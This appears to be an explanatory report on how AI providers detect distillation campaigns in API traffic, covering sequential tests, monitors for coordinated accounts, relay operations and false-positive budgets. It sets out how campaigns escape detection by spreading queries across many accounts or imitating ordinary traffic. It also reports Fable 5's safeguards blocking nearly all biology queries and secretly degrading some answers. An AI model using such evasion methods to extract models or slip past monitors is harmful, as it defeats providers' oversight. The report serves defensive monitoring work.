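Wald's formula also applies to honest customers. If a customer's traffic differs persistently from the reference, evidence accumulates against them just as it would against an attacker. Suppose the monitor ranks accounts against one another, and a medical coding firm scores higher than 80% of them every week, so its p-value is always about 0.2. Under the simple bet above, this multiplies the capital by 1.12 each week. The alarm sounds in the 42nd week, although the firm was never more than mildly unusual.

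Ville's inequality still holds, but its assumption fails because the firm's weeks are not exchangeable with the other accounts' weeks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) notes more generally that conformal test martingales do not reliably separate harmful changes from benign ones. In its experiments, only a small fraction of these martingales detected a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percent. A heavy user's sequential test therefore needs the same tolerance as a single test. The provider can rank the firm against its own past or its peers, or count only the distance above δ as evidence.

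A long honest history can delay detection. The simple bet's capital shrinks in a typical honest week and would be around 0.00004 after a year. If a thief then used the firm's API key for extraction and produced a p-value of 0.01 every week, the alarm would take ten weeks instead of three. Restarting the bet regularly shortens this delay but gives up the limit on false alarms over the account's whole life. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) uses a different guarantee, a minimum average time until a false alarm. If that average were 100 weeks, a provider with 1,000 honest accounts would see about ten false alarms a week, whereas a 1% lifetime limit would allow about ten in total.

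The choice of reference can also weaken the guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a similar martingale on classifiers that screen for unsafe content. The test compares all new data with one frozen reference set. Because reusing that set may make the p-values depend on one another, the paper does not claim a proven lifetime limit on false alarms. It checks the false-alarm rate only over the periods tested.

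For comparison, the same study uses a simpler method that a provider could adapt to heavy users. It runs a detector over many benign streams, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. About 3% of similar streams should trigger at least one alarm over a period of the same length. This accounts for repeated testing and dependence within each stream, but it needs many honest customers of comparable size. A service like the one in *ServeGen*, where 29 clients send 90% of the requests, has too few heavy users to estimate the 97th percentile well.

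## Legitimate groups of accounts that act alike

An attacker who spreads a campaign over many accounts avoids looking like a heavy user. Khilar simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week to collect training data. Each account sent about 33, as many as a typical user, and monitoring each account separately detected these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. To catch them, a provider has to look for groups of accounts with similar queries, but honest customers form such groups too.

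Providers already compare accounts. Anthropic says it has built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It also says Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several account types. CyberInsider reports that the American agencies that issued the September advisory recommend watching for coordinated behaviour across access routes. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies also want companies to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators.

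### Classes, company scripts and benchmark teams

Benign coordination is when honest accounts, connected or not, send similar queries in the same period. Suppose a lecturer gives 200 students the same statistics assignment. In the days before the deadline, 200 accounts with different names and payment cards ask about the same five problems, often in the exact words of the assignment. A retailer may run one product-description script in eight countries, with a separate account and API key for each. A team that tests AI models sends every model the same questions to make the scores comparable, and may split the questions among several accounts to finish sooner.

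Company records can clear the retailer, because all eight accounts belong to one verified business. The students share no such record, and some benchmark teams conceal who they are. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, registers accounts outside its own domain and runs its benchmarks incognito, according to the description of *Artificial Analysis*, a podcast interview with its founders. It presumably wants to stop providers from treating its tests differently. One of its measurements uses a fixed set of 60 prompts, some from public tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. The company says its evaluations have used more than a trillion tokens in total.

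Account evidence can make such a team look more suspicious. The warning signs in CyberInsider's summary of the advisory include new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and automated activity around the clock. An honest benchmark team that opens new accounts and runs its tests overnight would show both.

Research on social media had already found that honest coordination causes false alarms. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise state-backed Twitter campaigns from coordinated behaviour, such as accounts posting the same hashtag within a minute of each other. They compared ten campaigns with four honest groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users. In one version of the test, where a quarter of the groups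 were campaigns, precision was 98.5% when the classifier had seen the same groups before, but 60.2% when both the campaigns and the honest groups were new to it.

Vargas and colleagues then examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook honest groups for campaigns. Three coincided with events that gave many politicians something to post about: the State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency and Remembrance Sunday, all in 2019. They found no event to explain the other seven days, which had relatively little coordinated activity. A model provider could keep a calendar of exams and product launches, but these events would probably explain only some of its false alarms.

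### Scoring groups instead of accounts

Khilar tested whether a provider can find a coordinated campaign when it has no payment or network records to link the accounts. The honest traffic came from WildChat, and each anonymised IP address again stood in for an account. Khilar developed the methods on 24 weeks (the development weeks) drawn from a log with about a million user messages and 98,331 addresses. Khilar then froze the methods and ran them once on 17 later weeks that had played no part in the design (the untouched weeks).

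Each test covered one week and between 64 and 364 accounts, each of which had sent at least ten queries. To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 honest accounts with 50 attacking ones. In the untouched weeks, a detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm when the campaign was present but not on the same traffic without it.

The monitor first computes a fingerprint for each account. For account *a* with queries $x_1, \dots, x_{n_a}$ and embeddings $\varphi(x_k)$, it chooses several hundred random directions $\omega_j$ and calculates

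$$\rho_a(\omega_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{n_a} e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j \cdot \varphi(x_k)} .$$

Each query adds an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on its embedding. Similar queries add arrows at similar angles, which build up, while the arrows of varied queries largely cancel. The monitor subtracts what the same number of ordinary queries would give and rescales the result:

$$y_a = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\frac{\rho_a - n_a\mu}{\sqrt{n_a}} ,$$

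where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of a single query's arrows in the previous four weeks. The vector $y_a$ then describes how the account's topics differ from last month's traffic, so an account doesn't stand out merely because it asks about a popular subject.

Next, the monitor multiplies the vectors of every pair of accounts to measure how closely their differences agree. The leading eigenvector of the resulting table gives each account a weight, with the largest weights going to accounts whose differences reinforce one another. The smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight becomes the suspected group *G*.

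The two-scale test scores this group by comparing its concentration at two levels of detail:

$$T(G) = \log \bar S_{\text{coarse}}(G) - \log \bar S_{\text{fine}}(G) .$$

Here $\bar S$ is 1 for independent ordinary queries and larger for concentrated ones. It rises at the coarse level when queries share a topic and at the fine level when they are near-duplicates. A group with a coarse concentration of 60 and a fine concentration of 2 has a ratio of 30, which is a high score. If the retailer's script produces a coarse concentration of 60 and a fine concentration of 20, the ratio is only 3. Khilar expected honest groups to send many near-copies, like the retailer, and extraction campaigns to cover a topic without repeating themselves.

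One honest user can distort the choice of group. The table of pairs also compares each account with itself, so a student who asks about nothing but chemistry may get so much weight that the monitor overlooks a real group. A second detector, called hollowed selection, removes these self-comparisons. It also subtracts the week's average difference from every account, which gives $\tilde y_a$, and measures only whether two accounts differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction:

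$$R_{ab} = \frac{\tilde y_a \cdot \tilde y_b}{\lVert \tilde y_a \rVert\,\lVert \tilde y_b \rVert} \quad (a \ne b), \qquad R_{aa} = 0 .$$

The chemistry student then counts no more than anyone else. A third detector, multi-outlier selection, takes up to 20 suspected groups from the same table and keeps the highest two-scale score.

### The benign-coordination barrier

A search for the most coordinated group always finds one, even in a week without an attack. The monitor must therefore set its threshold above the scores that honest groups usually reach. Khilar calls this level the benign-coordination barrier. If ψ(*G*) is the score of group *G* and α the tolerated false-alarm rate, the barrier in a population of *A* accounts is

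$$B_\alpha(A) = \inf\{\tau : \Pr[\max_{G\ \text{honest}} \psi(G) \le \tau] \ge 1-\alpha\} .$$

With α at 1%, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive honest group stays below in 99% of weeks. A campaign is visible only if it scores higher. Khilar acknowledges that this definition nearly restates what a threshold is, but it is useful because the barrier depends only on honest traffic, so a provider can measure it before finding any attacks.

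For example, suppose the highest score from legitimate use is below 2 in 80 weeks out of 100, and a benchmark team raises it to 3 in the other 20. A threshold of 2 would cause false alarms in 20% of weeks. To keep that rate to 1%, the provider has to set the threshold at about 3, which misses an extraction campaign that scores 2.5, even in weeks when the benchmark team is inactive.

A single honest group can hide an attack. In a controlled study with an image classifier, Khilar added clusters of ten simulated users who sent half their queries to one narrow region. These clusters were about three to six times as concentrated as the attacks. With one cluster among 100 accounts, the detection rate of tests that measured concentration fell from 100% to zero.

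Real traffic was less coordinated, but the amount changed over time. Khilar compared the largest eigenvalue of the hollowed table in real weeks with its value after shuffling the queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that accounts are no more coordinated than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks, or 3.06 with a different encoder. A provider that measured its barrier only once could find it out of date within months, so Khilar resets the thresholds from whole past weeks.

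### When an honest group matches the campaign

Khilar also proves a limit that applies to every possible test of the queries, however sophisticated. Suppose that in a share π of honest weeks a group appears whose queries have the same joint distribution as the campaign's, and that the rest of the week's traffic is independent of it. A week with the campaign then looks exactly like an honest week with the matching group, so the test raises an alarm equally often in both:

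$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{campaign}] = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{matching honest group}] .$$

Alarms in weeks with the matching group are only part of all false alarms, so

$$\pi \cdot \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{matching honest group}] \le \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{no campaign}] \le \alpha .$$

Dividing by π gives the limit on detection:

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{campaign}] \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi} .$$

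If matching groups appear in 20% of weeks and the provider limits false alarms to 1%, no test can catch the campaign in more than 5% of the weeks when it runs. Out of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, 200 contain a matching group, and the limit allows ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 200 weeks, the test flags only 5% of them. Because these groups match the campaign, the test will flag the same share of weeks with the campaign.

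| Honest weeks with a matching group | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | No limit from this argument |

A better encoder or a larger model can't overcome this limit, because it follows from the match between the two groups. The limit applies only when that match is complete. If campaigns use 50 accounts and honest benchmark teams use ten, a test can use the difference. A provider can also use evidence from outside the query text, such as a verified employer or a consistent payment history, which may separate two groups that send identical queries.

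### Results on the untouched weeks

The table gives the results for the 17 untouched weeks, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The dataset campaign used generated mathematics problems from MetaMathQA, a public training set. In the benchmark sweeps, honest accounts split up the questions in GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. The volume scan is a simpler method that looks for topics with unusually many queries.

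| Detector | False alarms | Dataset campaign | GSM8K sweep, 10 accounts | GSM8K sweep, 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale | 1.8% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Volume scan | 1.5% | 61% | 46% | 46% |

The three main detectors caught the dataset campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, but they flagged honest teams of ten accounts as often as they caught the campaign. Only hollowed selection flagged the smaller team much less often, because it responds to the number of accounts that differ in the same direction. It would probably flag a company that runs its benchmarks from one or two accounts even less often.

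The 2% false-alarm rate does not include the benchmark sweeps, which Khilar tested separately. Suppose a ten-account team runs GSM8K in one week out of ten. Hollowed selection would raise an alarm in nearly all of those weeks and in about 2% of the rest, so the false-alarm rate for this team would be about 12%. If the provider includes the team's weeks in the history that sets the threshold, false alarms will decrease, but the monitor will miss campaigns that score no higher than the team.

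When the two-scale test caught a campaign in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts, so investigators could start from the list but would still have to find the rest. If a benchmark team set off the test, it would produce a similar list of honest accounts.

Attackers can reduce detection by making their traffic look like ordinary use. In Khilar's small distillation test, however, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student model at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did.

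### Topic shift, not extraction

In the development weeks, Khilar varied the material that groups of accounts sent, which shows what the two-scale test responds to. The results below include both attacks and honest benchmarking.

| Material | Purpose | Share of weeks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K questions, written by people | Extraction | 94% |
| Generated mathematics problems | Extraction | 79% to 93% |
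| Generated programming tasks | Extraction | 62% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | Extraction | 1% |
| GSM8K sweep from 3 or 10 accounts | Benchmarking | 79% to 80% |
| Sweep of MMLU, a test that covers many subjects | Benchmarking | 2% to 7% |

A group's subject matter predicts an alarm far better than its purpose does. Groups that concentrated on school mathematics, which is rare in WildChat, triggered alarms in most weeks whether they were copying the model or grading it. Groups that spread their queries over many subjects mostly avoided alarms, whichever of the two they were doing. Khilar concludes that the monitor detects coordinated topic shift rather than extraction.

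Further tests contradicted the idea that the two-scale score works by recognising campaigns that avoid near-duplicates. Adding near-duplicates should then have hidden the campaigns, but when Khilar included four rephrasings of each problem, detection fell only from 88% to 80%. Exact repeats lowered it from 79% to 73%. The test still caught the campaign in 94% of weeks when every mathematics problem had the same template around it. The retailer with one script in eight countries therefore can't rely on its repetitive wording to keep its score low, though it may still avoid being flagged if product descriptions are common in the provider's traffic.

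Khilar also tried to recognise training data more directly, with a classifier that separates dataset prompts from chat messages. Applied to the groups that the two-scale test had selected, it caught no campaigns at a 1% false-alarm rate, because in every week the accounts that looked most like datasets belonged to honest users. Some honest users evidently send batches of structured questions, so adding such a classifier to a similarity monitor may not stop it from flagging the benchmark teams.

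### Relays

A relay forwards its own users' requests to another company's model, and it may keep the answers for training. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, and had shown the customers Claude's answers. The customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic also said that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its models.

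Each account handled about 39 requests a week, close to the 33 in Khilar's simulated campaigns. But a campaign built on a mathematics dataset concentrates on mathematics, while a relay passes on queries from people who want help with code, essays or spreadsheets, the same kinds of query that the provider's honest customers send.

If the relayed traffic has the same distribution as ordinary users' traffic, matching honest groups are present every week. The share π is then 100%, and the limit α/π equals α. A monitor held to 1% false alarms would therefore catch the relay in at most 1% of weeks.

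Real relays may not match ordinary traffic so closely. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, forwarded requests only from selected users of certain coding tools, so its relay probably sent more programming queries than a random group of users would. A monitor might detect that excess, but traffic from a company that sells a legitimate coding assistant would show it too.

A relay account may also be unusually varied, because it combines many people's requests. Khilar did not simulate relays, but one experiment built similar accounts from random prompts by many real users. None of the three main detectors caught these accounts in any untouched week. However, hollowed selection scored weeks with these accounts higher than honest weeks in 88% of comparisons, so the mixture had some effect on the score. Using that effect to raise alarms would risk flagging honest accounts that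 many people share, such as a family's or a software platform's.

Providers therefore depend on evidence outside the queries. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks, then tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation. In a separate investigation, it found one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. An honest business with a dozen clients could have sent the same messages but would have had no reason to share those proxies.

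### Small campaigns in large populations

In Khilar's weekly tests, the attacker controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts. For a provider with 100,000 active accounts, a campaign of 50 accounts would be only 0.05% of the total. To test smaller shares, Khilar combined honest accounts from different weeks into larger populations and kept the campaign the same size. The thresholds in this experiment come from the test data, so the detection rates are better than a provider could expect.

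| Accounts | Attacker's share | Two-scale | Multi-outlier selection | Two-scale score of the attacker's true accounts above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows that the campaign remained distinctive enough at every size. The two-scale test missed it because, in larger populations, individual honest accounts with heavy or narrow traffic, like the chemistry student's, increasingly received the largest weights, so the test scored them instead of the attacker's accounts. Multi-outlier selection removes this distortion by working from the hollowed table. It also examines several groups, in case an honest group ranks above the campaign. But it needed thresholds that a provider can't set in advance, and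 with usable thresholds its best false-alarm rate was 5% instead of 1%. A real population of this size would probably be harder, because combining different weeks also breaks up honest groups that were active at the same time. At attack shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both accurate about false alarms and able to catch campaigns.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who published the code and a list of 184 predictions made before the experiments. Of those predictions, 74 failed. The traffic is consumer chat, and benign coordination could be more common on an API, because businesses that buy access are more likely to run scripts under several keys or benchmark models before choosing one. The study also uses anonymised addresses in place of accounts, so people who share an address count as one account, and one person who changes addresses counts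 as several accounts that act alike. The second error may create honest groups that wouldn't exist in a provider's own records.

Query text was more useful when other evidence had already identified part of a campaign. Khilar started with 30% of the attacker's accounts, then added the 50 accounts whose difference in topics from ordinary traffic most resembled theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000, though the method was given the number of accounts to find. It would work just as well on an honest benchmark team with ten accounts, so a provider that wrongly suspected three of them could accuse all ten.

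## What false-positive rate a deployed monitor can tolerate

The false-positive rate a provider can tolerate depends on how rare attacks are, how many cases staff can review, what happens to a flagged account, and which customers false alarms affect.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through this problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both but also flags one in 1,000 innocent events raises about 100 false alarms a day, so its precision is 2%. Precision reaches 66% only when the false-positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000 events. The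 true-positive rate matters much less, since a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions at that same false-positive rate still has a precision of 58%. The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude above what he required.

The same reasoning applies to API accounts. Let *b* be the base rate. A randomly chosen account is an attacker that the monitor flags with probability *b* × TPR, and an honest customer that it flags with probability (1 − *b*) × FPR. Precision is the first probability as a share of both:

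$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,\mathrm{TPR}}{b\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-b)\,\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which are being used to extract the model, and its monitor classifies each account once a month. With a true-positive rate of 90%, the monitor flags 900 of those 1,000 accounts. The table shows how many legitimate accounts it also flags, and how precision changes if only 100 accounts are being used for extraction.

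| FPR per account per month | Honest accounts flagged | Precision with 1,000 attackers | Precision with 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 2,997 | 23% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99% | 90% |

(The second column assumes 1,000 attackers, but the numbers are almost the same with 100.) At an FPR of 1%, eleven of every twelve flagged accounts are honest. Solving the formula for the FPR gives the highest rate that still achieves a target precision *q*:

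$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q} .$$

To reach 90% precision, a monitor needs an FPR of about 1 in 10,000 if there are 1,000 attackers, and about 1 in 100,000 if there are 100. Raising the TPR can't substitute for lowering the FPR. With 1,000 attackers and an FPR of 0.3%, catching every attacker would raise precision only from 23% to 25%.

Precision also depends on the number of attackers, so it can change even if the detector stays the same. If the provider bans 900 of the 1,000 attackers and no one replaces them, precision at an FPR of 0.3% drops from 23% to 3% the next month. A manager who judges the monitor by its precision could conclude that it had broken, when precision fell because the bans succeeded. If a large new campaign raised the number of attacking accounts to 10,000, precision at the same FPR would be 75%.

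### What reviewers can handle

A provider can set its first budget by counting the cases its staff can review. Suppose ten reviewers each spend 120 hours a month on alarms and need half an hour per case. Together they can review 2,400 cases. If 900 are real attackers, there is room for 1,500 honest accounts, which allows an FPR of 0.15% per account per month. In general, with capacity for *C* cases, *A* attackers and *H* honest accounts,

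$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{C - \mathrm{TPR}\cdot A}{H} .$$

With only 100 attackers, the same staff could handle an FPR of 0.23%, but only about 4% of the cases they reviewed would be real attacks. As attacks become rarer, staff capacity allows a higher FPR, but maintaining a given precision requires a lower one.

Axelsson thought staff would learn to ignore such a list even if they had time to investigate every alarm. He expected most operators to lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false. But he had to rely on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because no one had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

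In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked volunteers, recruited mainly through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, to decide whether to escalate simulated alarms to a senior analyst. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. One group of 25 volunteers saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other group of 26 saw 7 true and 43 false. The volunteers did not know how reliable the alarms were. The percentages in the first row below are shares of alarms, not false-positive rates.

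| | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of true alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the drop in the second row follows from the mix of alarms rather than from worse judgement. Suppose both groups escalated 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. The first group would escalate 20 true and 5 false alarms, so 80% of its escalations would be correct. The second would escalate about 5.6 true and 8.6 false alarms, so only 39% would be correct. The reported figures for the second group are close, with a median of 33% and a mean of 42%. Both groups also got about 75% of all decisions right.

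The time difference is better evidence that false alarms affect reviewers, because both groups judged the same number of alarms and the second took 40% longer. If the provider's ten reviewers slowed down as much on a list that was 96% false, they could handle about 1,700 cases instead of 2,400, and the tolerable FPR with 100 attackers would fall from 0.23% to 0.16%. But the volunteers took about 20 seconds per alarm, so the effect on a half-hour investigation could be different.

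The groups in the experiment did not differ significantly in how many true alarms they missed, though each volunteer in the second group saw only seven. Layman and Roden cite an earlier study of phishing emails in which detection suffered only when 99% of cases were false. A provider with 100 attackers and an FPR of 1% would face the same proportion of false cases.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed about a fifth of false alarms, as these volunteers did, an FPR of 0.3% would leave about 600 honest accounts facing action after review. Reviewers would probably misjudge the specialists who look most like extractors, because those who read only the queries have the same evidence as the detector.

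### The cost of a wrong action and of a missed attacker

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the two extremes a security team has to avoid. Acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A provider can choose a point between them by estimating two costs. Let $C_w$ be the cost of acting against an honest account, including lost business and the harm to the customer, and $C_m$ the cost of leaving an attacking account alone. The expected cost per account is

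$$b\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,C_m + (1-b)\,\mathrm{FPR}\;C_w .$$

Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR. If they rise by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, the change is worthwhile when

$$b\;\Delta\mathrm{TPR}\;C_m > (1-b)\;\Delta\mathrm{FPR}\;C_w .$$

This is the same as requiring that attackers make up more than a certain share of the *newly* flagged accounts:

$$\text{share of attackers among newly flagged accounts} > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m} .$$

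For example, suppose one threshold gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, and a lower one gives 90% and 0.3%. With 1,000 attackers among 1 million accounts, the lower threshold flags another 100 attackers and another 1,998 honest accounts, so attackers make up 4.8% of the new flags. If a wrongful suspension costs $500 and a missed attacker $5,000, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if that share exceeds 9.1%, so the provider should keep the higher one. Comparing the lower threshold's overall precision of 23% with 9.1% would lead to the wrong choice. If the provider only asked flagged customers for proof of identity, at a cost of $50 per mistake, the required share would fall to 1% and the lower threshold would be better.

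The harm from a missed attacker is hard to estimate because it depends on the rest of the campaign. In Khilar's test, answers to 1,000 queries gave a small student model almost half the improvement that 10,000 gave. An attacker who lost 90% of his accounts and data might therefore still get about half the benefit, so catching the last few accounts in a campaign can matter more to the provider than catching an average one. Once investigators have confirmed part of a campaign, they can justify a lower threshold for accounts linked to it by other evidence, both for this reason and because the base rate among those accounts is higher.

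In an extreme case of this trade-off, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic says it accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. If missing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one, minimizing expected harm supports blocking a request with only a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

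The same margin is harder to justify for extraction. A single dangerous answer about biology might do serious harm, but a missed extraction query gives the attacker only one training example, so the provider can usually wait for more evidence. Anthropic is concerned about more than lost revenue, though. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities to models without appropriate safeguards.

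### Rates for each group of customers

An average FPR can be low while one group of customers faces a very high one. Suppose specialists such as medical coding firms make up 1% of honest accounts, and the monitor flags 10% of them each month but no other honest customers. The overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 0\% = 0.1\% .$$

Of the 999,000 honest accounts in the example, 9,990 belong to specialists, and the monitor flags 999 of these, or 10%. If it instead flagged 0.05% of the other honest accounts and kept an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would still flag about 5% of the specialists. A monitor with the same overall rate could flag every member of a group that makes up 0.1% of honest accounts.

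A reviewer should also consider whether a flagged account belongs to the specialist group. With 1,000 attackers, 47% of all flagged accounts are attackers. But if attackers are as common among specialist accounts as elsewhere, the group contains about ten, and the monitor catches nine. Only 0.9% of flagged specialist accounts are then attackers, compared with all flagged accounts outside the group. A reviewer who applied the 47% figure to flagged medical coding firms would greatly overestimate how many were extracting.

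The safeguards on Fable 5 show such a difference, though they mostly serve purposes other than extraction. Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, yet a biologist would have found nearly every query blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found the share of prompts affected varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

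A provider can prevent this by setting a maximum false-positive rate for each group and one for all accounts. Raising the threshold for medical coding firms would keep their rate within the limit, but make it harder to catch attackers who copy the model's medical coding ability. Comparing each firm with other medical coding firms may miss fewer of these attackers. The provider could also keep the same threshold but require stronger evidence before acting against a specialist.

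### A separate budget for each action

An internal log entry hardly affects an honest customer, but a suspension can shut down a product that thousands of people use, so the provider can set a different threshold for each action. The budgets below illustrate this for the provider with a million accounts and are not industry standards or recommendations.

| Action | Illustrative maximum FPR per account per month | Honest accounts affected each month | Effect on an honest customer |
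|---|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | 1% | 9,990 | The customer notices nothing |
| Human review | 0.1% | 999 | An employee may read some of the queries |
| Throttling | 0.01% | 100 | The customer's product slows down |
| Suspension | 0.001% | 10 | The customer's product stops working |

The ten reviewers could handle the review budget, which would send them about 1,900 cases a month if there were 1,000 attackers. The suspension budget would still cut off about 120 honest accounts a year, which a provider might consider too many. Logging has drawbacks too. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests, and some testers withheld proprietary prompts because of this policy.

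No text detector described so far has shown a false-positive rate anywhere near 1 in 100,000 accounts, so suspension must also depend on other evidence. If a text alarm wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts, a check for payment cards shared with banned accounts wrongly flags 1%, and the errors are independent, only 0.001% of honest accounts, or 1 in 100,000, would trigger both. Requiring both would also catch fewer attackers. If the tests independently catch 90% and 70% of attackers, 63% would trigger both. Two alarms wouldn't be much stronger evidence than one if the same honest behavior can trigger both, as when a benchmark team sets off a text alarm and a rule that flags heavy use by new accounts.

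Anthropic's weapons safeguards use different flag rates for different actions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that uses little compute to check all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In one version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. Refusing that many exchanges would be intolerable, but the first classifier only decides which ones get a second check. The final system, which uses a different first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

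Extraction monitors can also respond to a flagged request without blocking the user. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a Fable 5 request as part of a distillation attempt, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system tells the user. An honest customer flagged by mistake would lose some quality but could keep working and would know what had happened.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that made answers to requests for help developing frontier language models less useful, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The system card, quoted by Willison (2026), contrasted this safeguard with the visible one for distillation. After criticism, Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible and apologised, according to a later post by Willison. Even at a low rate, hidden interventions are a problem because customers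 can't report or work around mistakes they don't know about. A provider that secretly weakens answers should therefore tolerate fewer false positives than one that only logs requests silently.

### Rates published for other monitors

The most precise production figures come from classifiers that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its updated classifiers, which checked inputs and outputs separately, raised refusal rates by 0.38%. The 2026 system reads each answer together with the query that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusal rate of 0.05% by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything.

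*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes a detector for attempts to manipulate a model over several conversation turns. It runs on a proxy, a server between the customer's software and the model, and blocks conversations whose wording matches enough suspicious patterns. The table compares these monitors with two extraction detectors described earlier.

| Monitor | Purpose | Published rate | Unit |
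|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Block weapons-related requests | 0.38% | Production traffic refused |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Block weapons-related requests | 0.05% | Production traffic flagged |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers at launch | Limit help with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one trigger |
| Corll's proxy detector | Block attempts to manipulate a model | 1.20% | Benign conversations |
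| The MMD detector of Liu and colleagues | Detect extraction | 0.3% | Honest windows of 1,500 queries |
| Khilar's two-scale test | Detect coordinated extraction | 1.8% | Weeks without a campaign |

The first three rates include correct flags as well as false ones. For rare misuse this makes little difference, because even if every flag in the 2026 weapons trial had been wrong, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.05%. The figure for Fable 5 is less useful for judging an extraction monitor, because it combines three kinds of classifier and doesn't show how often the distillation classifier triggered. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch but still trigger more readily than those on its Opus 5 model.

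The units make a large difference. If the 0.05% rate applies to each exchange, a firm that sends 10,000 ordinary requests a month should expect about five false flags a month. That may be tolerable when each flag blocks one answer. But if the provider suspended an account after one flag, and flags were independent, more than 99% of such firms would lose access within a month.

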